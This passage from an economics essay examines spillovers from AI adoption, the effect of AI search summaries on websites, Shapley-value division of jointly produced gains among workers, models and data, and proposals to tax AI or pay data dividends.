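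A boom in online advertising could look like a spillover in the study of AI workers. It could raise sales at many internet companies at once, and these companies hire from each other and employ many AI workers. The industry controls are too broad to remove this effect, because software companies, film studios and newspapers all fall in the same category. Well-run companies may also sell more and attract people from leading AI employers. Wang and colleagues don't control for lasting differences between companies, because the firms a company hires from change too little over time.

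They tried to address these problems with two instrumental variables, which gave estimates of 0.7% and 0.8%. One is how strictly states enforce non-compete agreements, which stop people from joining a competitor. This is sensible, but each company's average strictness depends on which states it hires from, which is partly its own choice. The other is the AI intensity of the firms that a company's sources hired from. The same advertising boom could affect those firms too, so this instrument does little to solve the reflection problem.

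Changes in federal and state tax credits for research gave Bloom and colleagues better outside variation. If California makes research cheaper, firms there do more of it for reasons unrelated to a Texas company's prospects. Researchers can then check whether the Texas company benefits. When Lucking and colleagues used tax credits this way, the estimated effect of useful research on other firms' market value fell by two-thirds, but its effect on their productivity persisted. Shared shocks can therefore explain much of what looks like a spillover, though apparently not the productivity effect behind the 57.7 cents.

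Similar tests are possible for AI. When a state stops enforcing non-compete agreements, researchers could compare companies that had long hired from that state before the change with companies that had not. If a software supplier switched on AI features for its client banks in stages, researchers could look at the profits of similar banks that use a different supplier.

### Websites that AI draws on

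AI search can affect people who neither use AI nor compete with the firms that do. When a search engine answers a question by summarizing a website, the site supplies the information but may lose the visitor.

*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) studies Google's AI Overviews, which are short summaries above the search results with links to their sources. Google excludes sexually explicit communities on the discussion site Reddit from these summaries but still lists them in ordinary results. The paper compares about 71,000 general communities with 34,000 adult ones, before and after the summaries spread to several more countries in August 2024. Daily comments in the general communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones, and the number of commenters by 12.4%.

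The gain was larger where people come for opinions and personal experience, perhaps because a summary can't replace a conversation. Then Google introduced AI Mode, which lets users ask follow-up questions without leaving the search page:

| Type of community | Extra comments a day with AI summaries | Extra comments a day after AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly facts | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| Mostly opinions and experience | 17.2 | 4.6 |

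After the design of the search page changed, the gain for opinion-based communities fell by almost three-quarters but stayed positive.

The size of the gain is uncertain. The estimate for comments is no longer statistically significant if, after August 2024, the two groups' trends diverged for reasons other than AI by more than 30% of their largest earlier divergence. Reddit could also gain comments but lose advertising revenue if many other people read only the summary.

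Other sites have fared worse. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that AI Overviews cut visits to Wikipedia by about 15%, and a field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks from ordinary search results to other websites by 38%. They also cite a 25% fall in questions on Stack Overflow, where programmers help each other, within six months of ChatGPT's release. Fewer questions mean fewer public answers, so programmers who don't use AI may lose too.

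### Could unpaid spillovers change who comes out ahead?

Suppose one use of AI is worth $100 to its user and another is worth $70. If each has spillovers three times as large as its direct gain, the totals are $400 and $280, and the ranking stays the same. The second use ranks higher only if its spillovers exceed the first's by more than $30. If the first has none, the second needs spillovers of more than about 43 cents per dollar of direct gain.

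The estimates fall on both sides of that:

| Source of the spillover | Gain to others per $1 of direct gain |
|---|---|
| Research by listed companies | $3.24 |
| AI adoption by banks | $4.65 |
| AI workers who change employer | $0.36 |
| The same, accounting for other IT hiring | $0.15 |

The figures for AI workers are rough because they compare the effects on sales if every company had 1% more AI staff. But the bank estimate is 13 to 31 times as large, and the reflection problem could inflate all three estimates. Nobody yet knows whether unpaid spillovers from using AI are large enough to reverse rankings based on direct gains.

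The older evidence on research is strong enough that ranking AI developers by profit alone would probably be a mistake. For firms that only use AI, a large difference in direct gains is still the better guide.

Spillovers could also reinforce a ranking. Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms' research benefits others less because these firms work in narrower technological niches. Knowledge that moves with AI workers also goes mostly to a few employers. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that, among firms that hired AI workers from other firms, the top tenth took 73% of those workers in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. A one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's centrality in this hiring network was associated with a value about 2.3% higher the following year, after accounting for the size of its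 AI workforce. This could be because the new staff brought useful knowledge, or because promising firms find it easier to hire.

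## Can a jointly produced gain be divided among contributors?

If researchers could trace every gain from AI, including the unpaid ones, they would know who ended up better off, which is a causal question with one right answer. They still would not know who produced the gains, and that question may have no unique answer when the contributors need each other. It matters because some people want to tax AI companies, or pay the people whose writing trained their models, based on what each contributed.

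### When contributions add up to too much

Measuring each contribution by how much value is lost without it can credit contributors with more than they produced together. Suppose a worker, an AI model and a dataset together produce something worth $90, and produce nothing if any of them is missing. Removing any one of them loses the full $90, so their measured contributions add up to $270, although there is only $90 to divide.

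Each figure correctly describes what would happen without one contributor. The figures can't be added because each is calculated with the other two contributors still present. Contributions measured this way can also add up to less than the total gain. A model trained on a billion web pages would be just as good if any one page were removed, so each page's measured contribution is about zero, even though the model needs the pages as a group.

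In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to make the shares add up. Imagine that the contributors arrive one at a time, and credit each with the value they add on arrival. The *Shapley value* is the average over every possible order:

Shapley value = average over all orders of (value just after the contributor arrives − value just before)

In the example, only the last contributor to arrive adds anything. There are six possible orders, and each contributor comes last in two of them, so each gets 2/6 × $90 = $30.

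*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) lists four attractive properties of this rule. The shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, anyone who adds nothing gets nothing, and the shares for two separate tasks can be added together. Shapley proved that no other rule has all four. This is a good argument for using the rule, but the $30 is not a measurement, because no experiment could show that the dataset produced exactly a third of the value.

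### One worker and two interchangeable models

Now suppose the worker needs only an AI model, and either of two models will do. The worker and one model make $90, and adding the other model makes no difference. The six orders are:

| Order of arrival | Worker adds | Model A adds | Model B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, A, B | $0 | $90 | $0 |
| Worker, B, A | $0 | $0 | $90 |
| A, worker, B | $90 | $0 | $0 |
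| B, worker, A | $90 | $0 | $0 |
| A, B, worker | $90 | $0 | $0 |
| B, A, worker | $90 | $0 | $0 |
| **Average** | **$60** | **$15** | **$15** |

In a market, the models' owners would probably undercut each other until the price was close to the cost of running the model, instead of getting $15 each. If that cost is almost zero, the worker keeps the whole $90. No other split is stable. If one owner were getting $15, the worker and the other owner could leave it out, still make $90, and share the extra $15.

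When all three contributors are essential, competition doesn't determine how they split the gain, because no two of them can produce anything without the third. The worker might get $80 or $10, depending on who bargains best.

The Shapley value therefore assigns credit according to one idea of fairness, while payment depends on bargaining power, which comes from being hard to replace. For the same reason, people doing the last few "weak link" tasks could earn nearly all income in some models of automation. A vendor may earn nothing if the worker can switch to an equally good rival, even though the worker needs one of the two models. The worker would lose $90 if both models were unavailable, but nothing if only one were.

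The Shapley value also depends on who counts as a single contributor. If one company owns both interchangeable models, it gets $45 instead of the $30 that two separate owners would get between them. In the example with three essential contributors, common ownership instead reduces the combined share. A company that owns the model and the dataset gets $45, whereas separate owners would get $60 between them. If 98 people each own an essential part of the dataset, each of the 100 contributors gets 90 cents, so the dataset's share rises from $30 to $88.20. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) makes the related point that someone has to specify the units and what each one builds on before dividing credit for an AI system.

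### Paying by Shapley value

The startup Parallel Web Systems already uses the Shapley value to pay website owners when AI agents use their content. According to Parallel (2026), its Index service, launched in May 2026, pays each source based on its estimated Shapley value in the agent's task, so content that is hard to replace earns more. Fortune (2026), which takes part in Index, reported that AI companies have mostly paid publishers fixed fees instead.

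Suppose an agent needs one fact to complete a task worth $90. If only one website has the fact, the Shapley value gives the site and the agent $45 each. If two sites have it, each site gets $15. In open bargaining the two sites might get nothing, so the Shapley value can give publishers whose content is easy to replace more than they would get by bargaining.

Estimating the shares is hard because an exact calculation requires the value of every possible combination of sources, and 30 sources have more than a billion combinations. For training data, valuing each combination could require training another model. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* instead samples 64 random orderings of the sources and uses small stand-in models. Parallel has an easier task because it credits only what an agent reads while working, but this leaves out everything the underlying model learned in training.

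*AME* (2026) argues that the Shapley value gives weak contributors undeserved credit from orders in which few others have arrived before them, and adds a penalty to reduce that credit. In the two-model example, all of Model B's $15 comes from the order in which it arrives just after the worker. But only the Shapley value has all four properties, so any adjustment that changes the shares gives up at least one of them.

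A fair division can also be a bad incentive. Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, studied a platform that divides a fixed budget among contributors who can choose whether to take part. If it pays by Shapley value, there may be no stable set of participants, because someone always wants to join or leave. A simpler rule always has a stable outcome, as long as contributors add less value when more of the others are present:

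payment = budget × value lost if the contributor leaves / total value

Suppose the budget is $90 and two writers could each produce the same article at a cost of $10. Under the Shapley rule, both write it and get $45 each. Under the simpler rule, one writer alone would get $90, but if both write it, neither gets anything because the platform could do without either. So only one writes it, which avoids duplicated work. The simpler rule fails when every contributor is essential, because each of the three in the first example would be owed $90.

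### What counts as AI?

Lawmakers who want to tax AI are partly worried about losing tax revenue from wages. The US government expects to collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes in 2026, compared with $404 billion in corporate taxes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). A law that taxes AI has to define what it taxes, but it doesn't have to divide a gain among contributors.

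Most proposals in May 2026 were vague. Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, proposed charging "a fraction of a cent" per unit of data but did not say what fraction. Senator Mark Kelly suggested that AI firms contribute to a fund but did not say how much, or whether the contribution would be a tax. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, asked how anyone would identify one robot or one token.

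Members of Congress then put forward more specific plans, including these four described by Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*:

| Lead sponsor | Month in 2026 | What the plan would tax |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | June | Ownership of large AI companies |
| Ron Wyden | August | Data-center operators' gross receipts |
| Greg Casar | August | Tokens, defined as "discrete units of data" |
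| Andrea Salinas | August | Electricity used by data centers, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour |

Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, shows how much such a law has to define. It applies to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI businesses. Such businesses include selling a model whose training took at least 10^25 calculations, a threshold the Treasury would have to adjust every year as training methods improve. They also include making chips that "will be used" in an AI data center, though a chip maker may not know whether a customer will run a chatbot or a weather forecast. Companies that also do other things would have to split off their AI business.

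Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that such boundaries would last. It isn't clear whether a firm that adapts someone else's model counts as a developer, and firms can relabel a product or change its design slightly to fall outside a definition. Among other options, they suggest taxing firms that market their products as AI, which might also discourage exaggerated claims.

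Casar's bill would charge large AI companies the greater of 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, and raise the rates if unemployment exceeds 5% (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to tax because there may be no sale. A company that used one to reduce workforce costs would pay the tax itself, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a statement from Casar's office. Tax officials would then have to judge whether a company cut jobs because of AI or would have cut them anyway, which even researchers with detailed records struggle to do.

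*Position* (2026) supports token taxes and proposes charging them as a percentage of the bill, which makes the definition of a token less important. A 10% tax on $1 of tokens would be 10 cents however the software divides up the text. But a firm that runs its own model has no bill to tax, and Faivre and Cen warn that taxing purchased AI could encourage firms to develop their own.

Electricity is much easier to measure than AI use. Salinas expects her tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies taxing 176 billion kilowatt-hours. The tax would cover data centers that do little AI work, which is a flaw if the aim is to tax AI but hardly matters if it is to make data centers pay for the strain they put on power grids.

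Critics object to AI taxes even where the definitions are workable. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that a tax on computing power would slow adoption, especially by small firms, and push investment abroad. It adds that labor's share of income would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. But smaller falls over several years could still leave the government with much less revenue than it would otherwise have collected.

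A related objection to taxing AI is that businesses use it to make other things, so the tax could raise prices along a supply chain. In an article for Brookings, Korinek and Lockwood therefore argue that a well-designed tax would treat AI services bought by consumers differently from AI that firms use as productive capital. That seems right, but it also requires defining consumer and business use, because a freelancer may use the same subscription for work and for planning a vacation.

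### Dividends for the people behind the data

Supporters of *data dividends* want AI companies to pay the public for the writing, art, code and other data used to train their models. Paying each person for their contribution would be nearly impossible, since removing one person's posts from the training data barely changes the model.

Sanders's bill attributes AI's value to "humanity's collective intelligence" and would take a flat 50% of each company rather than calculate each contributor's share. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a public fund, which could pay out 5% of its average value each year, minus running costs. If the fund's shares were worth $1 trillion, that would be up to $50 billion a year, or roughly $150 per American.

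The 50% is a political choice, not an estimate of what the public contributed. A company that had licensed all its training data would give up the same share as one that had copied all of it from the web for free.

Another proposal from June 2026 is meant to correct for this by presuming that a fixed share, perhaps half, of the unusually high profits from a very capable AI system came from shared data. That share would be taxable, but a company could reduce it by tracing the system's abilities to data it had licensed or otherwise acquired fairly. With $10 billion of such profits, a company would start with $5 billion taxable. If it could account for half of the data's contribution, that would fall to $2.5 billion. To show this, it would document where its data came from and run experiments to find out which data mattered.

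The proposal would give companies a good reason to keep records and pay for data, but it brings back the problem of essential contributors. Suppose a model can answer medical questions only because it learned from both licensed textbooks and free web pages. The company trains a version without the textbooks, which lacks the ability, and attributes all of it to licensed data. An auditor trains a version without the web pages, which also lacks the ability, and attributes all of it to shared data. Both experiments are sound. The law could use the Shapley value, which would attribute half to each, but no experiment can establish that this is the right rule.

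### Taxing income whatever its source

Other policies don't require anyone to decide what counts as AI or who produced the gain. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* (Tax Policy Center), Gordon and Patel prefer higher taxes on capital income in general, such as corporate profits and capital gains. They argue that a tax on AI either reduces its use, and so raises less money, or raises a lot because it hardly affects use.

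Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner estimate that AI could reduce US federal debt in 2056 from a projected 175% of GDP to between 126% and 136%. The largest reduction comes when AI replaces workers and income shifts to owners, even though the government taxes capital income lightly. If it taxed those gains at ordinary rates, debt would fall below its current level of about 100% of GDP.

The accounting example shows what each kind of tax would reach. The amounts are per client, before anyone changes their prices in response to the tax:

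| Who has the $100 gain | 20% tax on extra profit | 10% tax on AI bills |
|---|---|---|
| The only firm with AI | $20 | $2 |
| Clients | $0 | $2 |
| Vendor ($90) and clients ($10) | $18 | $11 |
| Accountants ($70) and clients ($30) | $0 | $2 |

The profit tax collects nothing when competition passes the whole gain to clients. A government that mainly wants to tax large fortunes may not mind, but one that needs to replace lost payroll taxes would. The tax on AI bills always collects something, but it isn't a tax on the gain, so it would also apply to a firm that gained nothing from its AI. When clients have the whole gain, competing firms would add the $2 to their fees, so clients would pay it.

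Profit taxes also miss unprofitable companies. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax for this reason. A capital gains tax could still reach investors who sell shares in these companies at a profit, but Holtz-Eakin told Bloomberg Government that Congress won't raise it. A general tax on capital income also falls on people whose income has nothing to do with AI. Limiting it to profits from AI would bring back the attribution problem, since a search company would have to decide how much of its advertising profit came from its AI.

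Large companies can also move profits to countries with low taxes. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes higher rates for the most profitable multinationals. It builds on an international plan under which countries would share the right to tax a quarter of a very large company's profit above 10% of its sales, according to where its customers are. If a company made $30 billion of profit on $100 billion of sales, $20 billion of the profit would be above that threshold. If a tenth of the sales were in France, France could tax 10% × 25% × $20 billion = $500 million. Nobody would have to work out how much France had contributed. But this part of the plan has stalled, mainly because of US objections, and higher rates for large companies would encourage them to split up.

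*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI firms commit in advance to donating part of their profits if those profits ever become extreme, such as 1% of world output, now more than $1 trillion a year. The trigger is a firm's total profit, so nobody has to separate the contributions of its model, staff and data. Firms may be more willing to sign because the commitment costs them little unless they become extraordinarily rich.

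The commitment is voluntary, however, and the high threshold could leave out very large gains. Ten firms with profits of 0.5% of world output each would together earn 5% without any reaching 1%. The clause also doesn't count the value that firms pass on to customers. If an AI company kept only 2.2% of the value it created, as innovators did on average in the past, it would have to create value equal to about 45% of world output before its profits reached 1%. AI worth a tenth of world output could put many people out of work without triggering the clause.
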